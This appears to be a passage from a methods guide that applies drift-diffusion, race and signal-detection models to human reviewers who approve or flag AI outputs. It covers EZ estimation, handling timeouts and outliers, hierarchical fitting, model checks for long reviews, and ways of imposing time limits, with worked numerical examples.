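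Counts alone cannot tell the two apart. Take two more invented reviewers, D and E, who both have the baseline values of v = 0.2 and a = 10. D starts three tenths of the way from "approve" to "flag". E starts midway, but her drift has an extra 0.11 toward approval, so her evidence moves toward "flag" at only 0.09 on bad outputs and toward "approve" at 0.31 on good ones. Both women flag 71% of bad outputs and 4% of good ones, which gives each a d' of 2.27 and a c of 0.58. Their mean decision times, in seconds, are different:

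| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | Correct approvals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (starts near "approve") | 23.9 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 23.9 |
| E (drift favors "approve") | 23.4 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 |

D's misses take about half as long as her hits because random noise can quickly carry her evidence over the nearby boundary. Her false alarms are slow because her evidence has to travel farther to reach the other boundary. E's misses take as long as her hits. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* gives the general rule that errors are slower than correct responses if the evidence starts nearer the correct boundary, and faster if it starts nearer the wrong one.

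A shifted start also matters less the longer a decision takes. In the first five seconds of reviewing a bad output, D is about fourteen times as likely to approve it as to flag it. Among decisions that last more than thirty seconds, she flags about 88% of bad outputs and 12% of good ones, the same as an unbiased reviewer. In a reward task in *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression*, participants likewise favored the better-rewarded response strongly in their fastest 30% of answers and only slightly in the rest. So an analyst can sort a reviewer's verdicts by speed and check whether her bias toward approval shrinks among the slower ones.

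The distinction also affects whether more time would help. If D and E both doubled their caution and kept their biases in proportion, their miss rates would fall from 29% to 9% for D and 14% for E. But if E's push toward approval were 0.25, stronger than her drift rate of 0.2, her evidence would move toward approval even on bad outputs. She would flag 38% of them at her usual caution and only 27% at twice that, because her evidence would move further toward approval the longer she read.

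Drift biases are common in laboratory tasks. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* reports a detection experiment in which participants moved their criterion for reporting a target from −0.13 in a liberal condition to 0.73 in a conservative one by changing how they accumulated evidence. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* examined how people's earlier choices affect later ones in six datasets. In the best model, earlier choices affected only the drift in four datasets, and both the drift and the starting point in the other two. Both papers study simple perceptual judgments, but they are a reason not to assume that a long run of approvals shifts only a reviewer's starting point.

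### Naming the boundaries

Many analysts label the two boundaries "correct" and "wrong". This works well enough for estimating v and a when the reviewer is unbiased, but it hides any bias toward one verdict. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* points out that a decision-maker can't start closer to the correct answer on average in a balanced test, because she doesn't know in advance which answer is correct.

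D's starting point is three tenths of the way to "correct" when the output is bad and seven tenths when it is good. With equal numbers of each, the average is one half, so she appears unbiased. Her errors would average 13.8 seconds and her correct verdicts 17.3, since most of her errors are quick misses. The analysis would probably attribute the fast errors to a starting point that varies randomly, although hers is always seven tenths of the way to "approve". In a test with mostly good outputs, the average starting point would be closer to "correct", so her bias toward approving would look like a bias toward the correct verdict.

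Labeling the boundaries "flag" and "approve" avoids this. Drift is positive for bad outputs and negative for good ones, and a constant added to the drift captures any bias toward one verdict. *Dynamic modulation of decision biases by brainstem arousal systems* calls this arrangement stimulus coding and the constant a drift criterion. In its contrast-detection task, where the boundaries were "yes" and "no", brief rises in arousal were associated with a smaller drift bias.

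### The EZ equations

The simplest way to estimate the parameters needs only three statistics for each reviewer and condition: the proportion correct, p, and the mean, M, and variance, V, of the response times for correct verdicts. Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman published the method in 2007 as the EZ-diffusion model. It starts from the formulas for accuracy and mean time above, together with a similar formula for the variance, and solves them backward. With s = 1, the estimates are

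- L = ln[p/(1 − p)]
- v = {L[p − ½ − p(1 − p)L]/V}^¼, with a minus sign if p is below ½
- a = L/v
- t₀ = M − (a/2v)(2p − 1)

where t₀ is non-decision time. L is an estimate of the product av, which is all that accuracy can supply. The variance then divides the product into its two factors, and the mean supplies the non-decision time.

Suppose the baseline reviewer also spends 8 seconds per output on initial reading and clicking. She gets 88.1% correct, with a mean response time of 27.0 seconds and a variance of 213.5. L is then 2.0. The expression in square brackets is 0.171, so v is (0.342/213.5)^¼, or 0.20. Caution is 2.0/0.20 = 10, and non-decision time is 27.0 − 19.0 = 8.0 seconds. Under a new time limit she gets 73.1% correct, with a mean of 13.8 seconds and a variance of 21.5. The same steps give v = 0.20, a = 5 and t₀ = 8.0, so the limit has halved her caution without changing her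 drift rate.

The equations fail when p is 0, ½ or 1. *Attention Networks in Deaf Youth* (2026) adjusted such values by 1/(2N) and required at least five usable trials and two correct responses in each condition. Those minimums make an estimate possible but are far too low for a precise one. By a rough calculation, the standard errors for the baseline reviewer would be about 0.03 for v and 0.9 for a with 100 outputs. With 20 outputs they would be about 0.06 and 1.9, too large to detect anything but a drastic change in one person.

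The method also assumes that the starting point is midway between the boundaries, and that the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time stay the same from trial to trial (*The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, 2017). Reviewer D's starting point is not midway. With equal numbers of good and bad outputs she gets 83.4% correct, so EZ would estimate av as 1.6 when its true value is 2. An extension described in *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* also estimates the starting point, using the mean time of incorrect responses, so it needs enough errors for that mean to be stable.

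EZ is very sensitive to stray response times because it relies heavily on the variance. *Comparing Eight Parameter Estimation Methods for the Ratcliff Diffusion Model* summarizes a critique by Ratcliff, who showed that lapses of attention and fast guesses can distort the estimates badly. Suppose the baseline reviewer judges 100 outputs and takes a phone call during one of them, so that one correct verdict takes three minutes. The variance more than doubles. Her estimated drift rate falls from 0.20 to 0.16, her estimated caution rises from 10 to 12.2, and her estimated non-decision time falls from 8 seconds to less than half a second.

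Analysts usually discard such outliers. For tasks with sub-second responses, Myers and colleagues report common fast cutoffs of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds and slow cutoffs of 1 or 1.5 seconds, and advise removing no more than 1–2% of trials. Review needs its own cutoffs, which the analyst should choose before comparing conditions. Recording when the reviewer switches to another window would give a better reason for excluding an item than a long response time alone. *Perceptual decision making* explains that even careful trimming slightly distorts the estimates, because the equations still assume that the longest times are in the data.

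### Verdicts that never came

Discarding timeouts is a much more serious form of trimming. Suppose the baseline reviewer works at her normal pace, but a limit cuts her off after 28 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds for weighing evidence. She would run out of time on 35% of the outputs. If the analyst drops those items and applies EZ to the rest, the reviewer's estimated drift rate is 0.36 instead of 0.20, her caution is 5.6 instead of 10, and her non-decision time is 13 seconds instead of 8. The limit would wrongly appear to have made her better at the task and less cautious.

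More sophisticated software can have the same problem. *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation* (2026) tested HSSM, a Python library for fitting diffusion models and related models. By default, HSSM uses only the trials with a response and ignores both the deadline and the missing verdicts, which can bias the estimates. The paper added an option to include the probability of missing the deadline in the fit, which brought the estimates closer to the true values in simulated data. A missing verdict shows that the evidence had reached neither boundary by the deadline. To use that information, the analyst needs a record of every timeout and the time limit that applied.

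### When the parameters vary between items

EZ assumes a constant drift rate, which is doubtful for review because real outputs differ in difficulty. Suppose a reviewer with a caution of 10 has a drift rate of 0.3 on half of the outputs and 0.1 on the other half. Most of her errors come from the harder outputs, which also take longer, so her errors average 21.9 seconds and her correct verdicts 18.6. Variation in the starting point instead produces fast errors, because on some trials the evidence starts close to the wrong boundary.

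An analyst who doesn't separate misses from false alarms can mistake these patterns for bias. Mixed difficulty tends to make both kinds of error slow, and a variable starting point tends to make both fast. A fixed lean toward approval makes misses fast and false alarms slow, as it does for D.

Varying non-decision time is a particular concern when outputs differ in length. If initial reading time varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, EZ would estimate the baseline reviewer's drift rate at 0.19 and her drift rate under the time limit at 0.16, although both are 0.20. The extra variance has a larger effect under the limit because her decision times vary less, so the limit appears to slightly reduce her ability. Using outputs of similar length, or recording when the reviewer finishes her first reading, would reduce the problem.

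The full diffusion model adds parameters for all three kinds of variability, but they are difficult to estimate. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, cite a simulation study in which EZ captured individual differences but the full model failed to recover them in its variability parameters. They also cite a blinded comparison of many modeling teams, in which a variant of EZ was best at locating group-level effects. This is probably because random noise in the fast responses affects a mean less than a whole distribution, especially with few trials per person. For a small oversight study, EZ is probably the better starting point, unless the error times are clearly inconsistent with it.

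### Fitting all reviewers together

Hierarchical diffusion models pool information across reviewers, as the mixed probit model does for d' and c. Most are Bayesian, so the analyst specifies a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, called a prior. The software combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which gives an estimate of each parameter and its uncertainty.

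HSSM and EMC2, an R package, both let the analyst write a regression formula for each parameter. In EMC2's introductory example, drift depends on the stimulus, and boundary separation depends on whether participants were told to emphasize speed or accuracy. Copying these formulas to study time limits would be a mistake, because drift couldn't change with the limit and any loss of accuracy would be attributed mainly to caution. To find out whether a limit affects caution or drift, the analyst has to let both depend on it, and preferably non-decision time too.

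The drift formula can also include a constant bias toward one verdict. If the analyst codes bad outputs as +1 and good ones as −1, the slope is the drift rate and the intercept is this bias. EMC2 takes the lower and upper boundaries from the order of the response labels, so the analyst can use "approve" and "flag" directly. In EMC2's *DDM* documentation, the starting point is a proportion of the distance between the boundaries, and 0.5 means no bias. HSSM places its boundaries at −a and a, so the baseline reviewer's caution of 10 would be a = 5 in HSSM.

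The prior needs attention because most examples come from fast tasks. In their worked example, Myers and colleagues use a prior that keeps boundary separation between 0 and 2 and non-decision time between 0.1 and 1 second. The baseline reviewer's boundary separation of 10 and non-decision time of 8 seconds are far outside these ranges. Recording times in minutes would bring both within range, giving v = 1.55, a = 1.29 and t₀ = 0.13, with the same predictions. Whether the model suits decisions that last minutes would still need separate evidence.

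Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove offer a shortcut that combines EZ with hierarchical fitting without computing the probability of every response time. Their model uses the EZ equations to predict each person's number of correct responses and the mean and variance of their response times, allowing for sampling error in all three. Because it needs only these summary statistics, it could in principle be applied to published studies whose raw data were never released. However, its formula for the error in the variance is exact only for normally distributed times. Decision times have a long right tail, and for the baseline reviewer the squared standard error of the variance would be nearly four times what the formula gives, so the model may understate the uncertainty in its estimates for individuals.

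### How many outputs, and how many reviewers

The number of verdicts needed depends on the method. Myers and colleagues say the χ² method, an older method that compares binned response times, needs at least 500 trials per person. Maximum likelihood needs about 40 to 50, with at least ten in each condition, and Bayesian methods may need fewer. At three minutes per output, a reviewer would take 25 hours to give 500 verdicts and two and a half hours to give 50.

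Pooling information across people makes shorter sessions workable. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 150 experimental designs, with 20 to 320 people each completing 20 to 320 trials. Even with 20 people, their model estimated without bias how a predictor, such as an experimental condition, affected one of the parameters. For the same total number of trials, adding people improved precision more than adding trials per person, so 80 reviewers judging 20 outputs each would be a better design than 20 reviewers judging 80 each.

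The parameter values themselves were less trustworthy. The model often underestimated average non-decision time, even in large samples, and Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove recommend it for estimating differences between conditions or the effects of predictors. Their simulated people followed the simple diffusion model exactly, so the results can't show how well the method works when phone calls interrupt people or outputs vary in difficulty.

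Ranking individual reviewers requires more data than comparing conditions. Frischkorn and Schubert report a study that tested people twice on three tasks. On average, 44% of the variance in drift rates was consistent across tasks and occasions, compared with 32–36% for boundary separation and non-decision time. Drift rates from a single task had reliabilities between 0.38 and 0.69. A reviewer who seems cautious when checking summaries may therefore not be cautious when checking code, and a manager shouldn't judge her from one short test.

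### Checking the fit

Before collecting data, an analyst can run a parameter recovery study by simulating reviewers with known parameters, fitting the model to their verdicts and response times, and comparing the estimates with the true values. Myers and colleagues do this for one simulated person with 500 trials, 150 of one stimulus and 350 of another. The true boundary separation was 1.2, and two fitting methods returned 1.17 and 1.23. Both recovered the starting point and non-decision time almost perfectly, but their drift rate estimates were less accurate. For the rarer stimulus, the true drift rate was 1.25 and the estimates were 1.35 and 1.49, the second 19% too high. Bad outputs are often the rarer stimulus in review, so a recovery study should use the planned number of bad outputs as well as the planned total.

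A Bayesian fit explores possible parameter values in several separate chains, and the first check afterward is whether the chains ended up moving around the same values. The R-hat statistic compares the variation within chains with the variation between them, and a common rule accepts values below 1.1. A model that describes the reviewers badly can still pass, because the check only shows that the calculation worked.

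A posterior predictive check tests the model itself. The analyst simulates new verdicts and times from the fitted parameters and compares them with the real ones, separately for hits, misses, false alarms and correct approvals. Comparing the times by which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each kind of verdict had occurred reveals more than comparing means. In an example from Myers and colleagues that used deliberately rough parameter values, the model predicted 77% accuracy for one stimulus, and the accuracy in the data was 76%. But it predicted that 90% of the errors would occur within about 0.6 seconds, when in the data this took 0.8 seconds.

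Even the full model can fit error times poorly. *Vision for the blind* included variability in drift and starting point when fitting data from an experiment that varied both bias and the emphasis on speed or accuracy, but the model still fitted the fastest errors poorly. The paper raised the cutoff for fast guesses from 0.2 to 0.28 seconds mainly to improve that part of the fit. An oversight study that changes its exclusion rules for this reason should report the estimates under both rules, because fast errors are also the evidence for a shifted starting point.

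## Checking that the diffusion model fits slow review

Estimates of drift rate and caution are only meaningful if each verdict comes from a single run of accumulating evidence. That is plausible when someone takes less than a second to decide whether a string of letters is a word. Longer decisions are more likely to involve several stages, as Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*. Some psychologists advise using the diffusion model only for tasks with average response times below 1.5 seconds, and a three-minute review takes 120 times as long.

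### How a long review breaks the assumptions

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or flag a change that an AI system made to a company's billing program. She reads the new code, searches the rest of the program for places that use it, starts the automated tests, waits for them to finish, reads the results and gives her verdict.

The diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives at a constant average rate from the moment she opens the code until she responds. But she may learn a little from reading, nothing from searching, and almost everything from one failed test. If the code looked fine until the test failed, the evidence also changed direction. Her estimated drift rate would depend heavily on when she ran the tests, and a colleague who always ran them first would seem more able.

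The model also assumes one continuous decision, and the meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists this single-stage processing among the model's central assumptions. The code reviewer makes at least three decisions: whether the code looks plausible, whether the tests are worth running, and whether the results justify a flag. The standard model always predicts a long tail of slow responses, but adding stages together makes the distribution of her total response times more symmetric. If a review consists of four independent stages whose durations follow the same skewed distribution, the total is half as skewed as each stage.

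The assumption of fixed boundaries is also doubtful. In the model, the reviewer decides before she opens the code how much evidence she needs, and she doesn't change that amount during the review. In practice, she might want more evidence once she sees that the code handles refunds, and accept less when she is almost out of time.

Non-decision time is usually about 0.15 to 0.25 seconds when people respond with a key press in a laboratory task, but in a code review it includes waiting for the tests. The baseline reviewer has a drift rate of 0.2, a caution of 10 and a non-decision time of 8 seconds. If the tests add 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the EZ equations give estimates of 0.15 for her drift rate and 13 for her caution, so the slow test server would make her seem less able and more cautious than she is.

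### Evidence from slower decisions

The early experiments that tested what the parameters mean used fast tasks. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes one in which people judged the color of squares made of green and orange pixels.

Boag and colleagues cite several studies that extend this work to slower decisions, including three experiments with a two-choice task that took several seconds per trial. The experiments varied difficulty, instructions to be fast or accurate, the complexity of the key presses, and the payoffs for each answer. The results resembled those from fast tasks, which is good evidence that 1.5 seconds is too strict a limit. But the longest decisions they mention in this context took about 10 seconds, and none of these experiments shows that the model works for a reviewer who spends minutes searching through files.

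Researchers have also fitted the model to judgments about news headlines, which are closer to review because people have to read something and may judge whether it is true. Lin, Bear and colleagues (2022), in *Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior*, analyzed six studies in which 5,633 people said whether they would share headlines. Some participants first rated the accuracy of a single headline. This prompt did not change their caution, meaning that they deliberated no more than the control group. It did make the truth of a headline affect their drift more strongly, meaning that they paid more attention to accuracy. A similar reminder might help reviewers without slowing them down, although deciding whether to share a headline differs from deciding whether an AI's answer is wrong.

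Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data on online sharing and found that people were instinctively inclined to share misleading news and that deliberation curbed this inclination, especially in older and more cautious people. The standard diffusion model would represent this inclination as a shifted starting point, which people set before they see the headline. But if the shift is larger for misleading headlines than for accurate ones, people must already have taken in something about the headline, which would suggest two stages of processing.

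Longer texts make the problem worse. In *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 102 students read 30 short scenarios and moved a slider to show whether they would rather consult an AI or a person. The fitted non-decision time was about 2.4, presumably in seconds. At four words a second, that is enough time to read only about ten words, even without allowing for moving the slider. So the model's estimate of the time spent weighing evidence probably includes much of the reading.

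Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas report that drift rates correlated with slider positions at 0.74 on average, and they take this as support for the model. However, the choices they fitted came from the same slider, so some agreement was inevitable. A better test would be how well the model predicted response times, which they don't report. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* applies a version of the model to ability tests and mock-exam questions, which are further from the original tasks, but this does not validate the model for them.

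### Race models and falling boundaries

A race model gives each possible verdict its own accumulator, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. This suits a reviewer with three options, such as approve, flag and send to a specialist, because the standard diffusion model allows only two responses. It also suits cases where evidence for one verdict isn't equally strong evidence against the other. For example, a passed test may be only a weak reason to approve a change, even though a failed test is a good reason to flag it.

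Race models can also distinguish higher urgency from lower caution, which look alike in the standard model. Strickland and colleagues measure "quality" as the difference between the accumulation rates for the correct and incorrect responses, and "urgency" as their sum. Suppose that on bad outputs a reviewer accumulates evidence at a rate of 0.6 toward "flag" and 0.4 toward "approve", and a time limit raises these rates to 0.8 and 0.6. Quality is still 0.2, but urgency has risen from 1.0 to 1.4, so she will respond sooner even though her thresholds haven't changed. A diffusion analysis might attribute the faster verdicts to lower caution.

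The usual race models still assume a single uninterrupted decision, so they do not fit a review in which the reviewer alternates between reading, searching and testing.

Falling boundaries are a better choice when there is a hard time limit. A reviewer with ten seconds left has little reason to wait for strong evidence that may not arrive in time. The baseline reviewer's boundaries are each 5 units from the midpoint, and 88% of her verdicts are correct. If the boundaries have fallen to 2 units from the midpoint by the time she responds, only 69% of those late verdicts are correct. A model with fixed boundaries would not reproduce this decline and would predict too many very slow responses.

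Decision boundaries may fall over time even without a deadline. In *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues explain that lowering them can be the best policy when people don't know how hard an item is. If a decision is taking a long time, the item is probably hard, and waiting longer may not be worth it.

Slow verdicts may be less accurate because the decision boundaries fall over time or because harder outputs produce slow errors. To help distinguish these explanations, an analyst can randomly assign similar outputs to conditions with and without a time limit. If accuracy falls more steeply with response time under the limit, falling boundaries become a more likely explanation. Models with changing boundaries take much more computing time to fit, so it makes sense to look for this pattern first.

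### Searches that end at the first error

Many reviews are closer to a search than to a gradual weighing of evidence. For example, an AI's answer may contain ten claims, and a single false one makes the answer bad. The reviewer checks the claims in turn, flags the answer as soon as she finds an error, and approves it if she reaches the end without finding one.

Suppose each claim takes her 15 seconds, and a bad answer has one false claim in a random position. She recognizes a false claim 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a true one 2% of the time. Her verdicts would look like this:

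| Verdict | Frequency | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 83% of bad answers | 78 s |
| Miss | 17% of bad answers | 150 s |
| False alarm | 18% of good answers | 80 s |
| Correct approval | 82% of good answers | 150 s |

The reviewer stops once she finds an error, so her flags are fast and her approvals slow, whether or not they are correct. A diffusion model would probably fit this with a starting point near "flag". But her c is only −0.03, so the model would also need a drift toward "approve" to cancel the starting point's effect on her verdicts. The fit would wrongly give her two opposing biases.

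A time limit also affects a search differently. If this reviewer has only 75 seconds and approves any answer she hasn't flagged when time runs out, she checks only the first five claims. Her hit rate falls to 46% and her false-alarm rate to 10%. Her d' drops from 1.87 to 1.19 and her c rises to 0.71, although she recognizes errors just as well and objects just as readily as before. The remedy is to give her time to finish or to show her the riskiest claims first. Giving her more than 150 seconds would help only if she used the extra time to recheck.

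Analysts can model a search like this as a series of separate decisions, one about each claim. Boag and colleagues note that race models can combine several pieces of evidence with "and" and "or" rules. Here the "or" rule makes the answer bad if any of the ten claims is false, and the "and" rule makes it good only if all ten are true. The model also needs a rule for the order in which the reviewer checks the claims, which analysts can get from logs of what she opened.

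### Models that predict confidence

Some organizations may want to use reviewers' confidence to decide which outputs need a second check. The standard diffusion model can't predict that confidence. In the model, a reviewer flags an output whenever her evidence reaches the same boundary, so she should be equally sure of every flag. In practice, people's confidence varies, and in many tasks it is lower after slow decisions.

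One solution is to assume that people keep gathering evidence after they decide. The extra evidence tends to support correct verdicts and undermine wrong ones, so people are more confident when they are right. This explanation works less well when a single click records both the verdict and the confidence, as on a scale from "surely bad" to "surely good". A race model can instead base confidence on how far behind the losing accumulator was.

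Calder-Travis and colleagues compared several extensions of the diffusion model using a new experiment on perceptual decisions. Their results favored the idea that confidence reflects the strength of the evidence minus a penalty for time taken. They also found that people did not adjust this penalty perfectly to the task.

For long reviews, an analyst would have to decide which time counts toward the penalty, because two minutes spent waiting for tests gives a reviewer no reason to be less sure of the result. Asking a reviewer to rate her confidence may also change how she decides, so some reviewers should do the same task without ratings.

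### Checks for a long review

The analyst first needs the review software to record when the reviewer opens each file or source, searches, starts a test, receives the result and gives a verdict. If the reviewer did nothing else while waiting for a test, the analyst can subtract the wait from the total review time. If she kept reading, subtracting it would remove time she spent weighing evidence.

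Idle time is harder to identify, because someone reading a long function without scrolling produces the same log as someone who has left the room. A pause button helps if people remember to use it. Otherwise, the analyst needs an idle cutoff longer than the time it takes to read a full screen.

Fitting the model only to the last phase, from the test result to the verdict, is risky because the reviewer may have made up her mind earlier. Boag and colleagues warn against using standard models for tasks where people see the material first and have to wait before responding, since the decision may already be over when the measured time begins. A better design is to show the reviewer one claim beside its source and have her give a verdict immediately. Those decisions might take only a few seconds, but we would learn little from them about how well she searches a whole document.

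The next step is a posterior predictive check, which compares the real response times for each kind of verdict with simulated ones. In long reviews, clusters that the simulation doesn't reproduce can show how the reviewer gathered evidence. If approvals cluster around the time needed to read the whole output, the reviewer is probably searching from beginning to end. If flags cluster just after test results arrive, her evidence came in jumps. Comparisons for rare verdicts need cautious interpretation, because with only 20 misses, the 10th percentile of their response times depends on about two reviews.

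A diffusion model can match the hit and false-alarm rates but still mispredict response times, so checking the rates alone isn't enough. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* studied drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. A model with constant drift and fixed boundaries predicted the drivers' choices as well as one in which both changed during the decision, but it failed to predict how response times changed with the time the oncoming car would take to arrive.

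The analyst can also use simulated data to check whether the standard model would mislead her. She can simulate reviewers who search claim by claim, fit the diffusion model to their verdicts, and look for biases in the estimates. If the real data produce similar estimates, she shouldn't interpret those estimates as biases without further evidence. She should also check whether response times change over the session, since people learn, tire or become impatient, and the standard model assumes stable behavior within each condition.

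### When the model fails

If no model reproduces the response times, the analyst should not report drift rates or caution. She can still test whether more time helps by measuring d' at several fixed times, which requires no assumptions about how evidence accumulates.

Logs can help explain why a reviewer misses errors when the location of each error is known. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 bad outputs, opens the passage containing the error in 30 of them, and flags 27 of those. She approves the other 20 without reaching the error. Her hit rate is 54%, but she flags 90% of the bad outputs where she reaches the error. Most of her misses come from stopping too early or looking in the wrong place, so more time or a better search tool would probably help her more than training in recognizing errors.

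## Choosing a time limit for a study

To measure d' at several times, a study needs a rule for how long the reviewer may take. Two rules can produce the same average time but leave her with different choices, which affects her verdicts and what an analyst can learn from them.

### Ways to impose time

| Method | What the reviewer still controls | What the data can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-paced review | When to stop | d', c and caution at the pace she chose |
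| Soft request for speed | When to stop, and how to interpret the request | d', c and caution at two or three paces |
| Hard deadline | When to stop, up to the limit | d' and c, and caution only if she often finishes early |
| Answer demanded at a signal | Which verdict to give | d' and c at each signal time, but not caution |
| Fixed viewing time | How much of the viewing time to use | d' and c at each viewing time, but not caution |
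| Payment that falls with time | When to stop, at a known price | d', c and caution at each price |

The estimates of caution assume that the diffusion model fits the task.

Self-paced review is closest to ordinary work, but its results mix the reviewer's ability with the pace they chose. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, calls such a result a snapshot. If reviewers score higher with one interface than with another, the first may just have encouraged them to slow down.

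A soft request, such as "please work quickly", is the easiest method to set up. Heitz points out that people interpret these requests differently, tend to drift back to their usual pace, and have trouble distinguishing more than three levels of urgency. The common instruction to be both fast and accurate is worse, because it leaves each person to decide how to balance the two.

Asking people to respond quickly has a different effect from setting a deadline. Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020), in *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect*, combined requests and deadlines in three experiments on simple visual judgments. In the first, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They took 0.56 seconds on average and got 84% right when asked for accuracy under a deadline, but took 0.57 seconds and got 78% right when asked for speed with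 no deadline.

In the model that fitted all three experiments best, requests for speed mainly lowered people's starting boundaries, while deadlines mainly made the boundaries fall faster during a decision. Drift rates were also lower after requests for speed in all three experiments, and under deadlines in two of them. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (2021) likewise argues against attributing the whole trade-off to caution. An analyst who wants to know how reviewers behave under a hard limit should therefore impose one rather than ask them to hurry.

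Falling boundaries are harder to estimate than fixed ones. *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model* (Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes using information about non-decision time to constrain the estimates. In a review study, recording when the reviewer finished her first reading might supply some of that information.

With a response signal, the reviewer has to answer when a tone sounds or a message appears, neither earlier nor later. If the timing is unpredictable, she can't adjust her caution to it in advance. Dambacher and Hübner, in *Investigating the speed-accuracy trade-off*, compared signals with deadlines in a task where people judged whether a digit was odd or even while ignoring the characters beside it. In their third experiment, people needed 14 to 32 milliseconds longer with signals than with deadlines to reach the same accuracy, probably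 because listening for the signal took some attention.

Waiting for the signal caused a larger problem. Misleading neighbors made the task harder at every deadline, but their effect disappeared at the longest signal interval because people had already decided and were waiting to answer. If reviewers had to wait three minutes for a signal before answering, one who found an error after 40 seconds would look the same as one who needed 170 seconds.

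Deadlines leave more room for strategy than signals do. In Dambacher and Hübner's study, average scores under deadlines were 8,425 points with performance-based pay and 6,969 with flat pay, while scores with signals hardly differed. Deadlines are therefore better for finding out what motivated reviewers can achieve in a given time, and signals are better for tracking how evidence accumulates.

A study can combine free responses with signals by using response-time titration, a method Heitz describes. Reviewers answer when they are ready, but on some items a signal interrupts them and they must answer at once. The uninterrupted items provide response times for estimating caution, and the interrupted ones show how much the reviewers knew when the signal came. Reviewers need practice to answer the signal promptly because interruptions are fairly rare.

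With a fixed viewing time, the output disappears after a set period and the reviewer then gives a verdict. The reviewer may have stopped weighing evidence before the output disappeared. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* models this by ending accumulation when the evidence reaches a boundary or the display disappears, whichever comes first. If the display disappears first, the choice is whichever side the evidence favors at that point. Caution can therefore affect accuracy without affecting the recorded response time.

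In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, five people watched moving dots for a time the experimenter chose, gave their answer, and then set a clock to the moment they felt they had decided. Reviewers could similarly mark where in a document they made up their minds, although the mark would depend on memory and introspection.

### Paying for speed

A payment rule can put an explicit price on time. Under what Heitz calls "pure payoffs", a correct verdict earns D − kt and a wrong one loses kt, where D is the value of being correct, k is the price of a unit of time and t is the time taken. Maximizing this payment is equivalent to minimizing the Bayes risk, which *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* (Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall, 2014) describes as a weighted sum of decision time and error rate.

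Suppose the baseline reviewer from the diffusion examples, who has a drift rate of 0.2, pays one penny per second. Her best caution is her usual 10 if a correct verdict is worth 141 pence. If it is worth 54 pence, her best caution falls to 5, which gives 73% accuracy in about 6 seconds.

But at the lower rate, she would earn about 26 pence per output after paying for her 8 seconds of non-decision time, and she could earn as much by clicking at random as soon as the output appeared. An analyst should check for this before using a payment rule.

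People also need time to learn what a rule rewards. Heitz reports that when experimenters changed the incentive only through the pause between items, even the most responsive people could need 20 trials to adjust. At three minutes per review, 20 trials take an hour, so a review study should explain the rule and let people practice. *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making* (2024) also showed participants their points per minute after every trial.

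### The time-accuracy curve

Measurements of d' at several times can be summarized by a curve:

d'(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t0))) for t above t0, and 0 before that.

Here t0 is the moment when verdicts first become better than chance, b sets how quickly they improve, and L is the level that d' approaches. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits the equation to Wickelgren and measures t up to the response rather than up to the signal. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* applies the curve to a reading task in which people judged whether Mandarin sentences were acceptable.

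Suppose a reviewer has L = 2.5, t0 = 30 seconds and b = 1/60 per second. She learns nothing useful in the first 30 seconds, and each minute after that closes 63% of the remaining gap to 2.5.

| Time | d' | Percent correct, if unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 45 s | 0.55 | 61 |
| 90 s | 1.58 | 79 |
| 180 s | 2.29 | 87 |
| 600 s | 2.50 | 89 |

Going from 90 to 180 seconds raises her accuracy by about nine percentage points. The next seven minutes add only two.

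The diffusion model predicts a different curve if there are no boundaries and the reviewer simply reports which way the evidence points when time runs out. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, describes this version of the model. After t seconds, the average evidence for bad outputs and for good ones lies 2vt apart, and dividing this distance by the standard deviation, s√t, gives

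d'(t) = 2v√t/s.

For the baseline reviewer, with v = 0.2 and s = 1, d' is 2 after 25 seconds, 4 after 100 and 8 after 400. Quadrupling the time doubles d', which has no upper limit. The time t excludes any initial reading time.

Zhang describes two changes that would make the curve level off. Evidence may leak, so that the reviewer forgets early findings as she reads. Or the drift rate may vary between outputs, because some errors look right however long she studies them. If drift varies with a standard deviation of η, then d' approaches 2v/η as time increases. With η = 0.16, the baseline reviewer's d' is 1.56 after 25 seconds and 2.12 after 100, and it never exceeds 2.5. Taking notes might help with a leak, but the reviewer would need another source of evidence to catch errors that look right.

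A reviewer's d' can also level off because she stops when she reaches a decision boundary. With a caution of 10, the baseline reviewer's d' rises no higher than 2.36 however long the time limit is, but with a caution of 20 it could reach 4.19. A flat curve therefore does not prove that she can't do better. If she often finishes well before the longest time limit, the analyst can offer a larger reward for accuracy and see whether d' rises.

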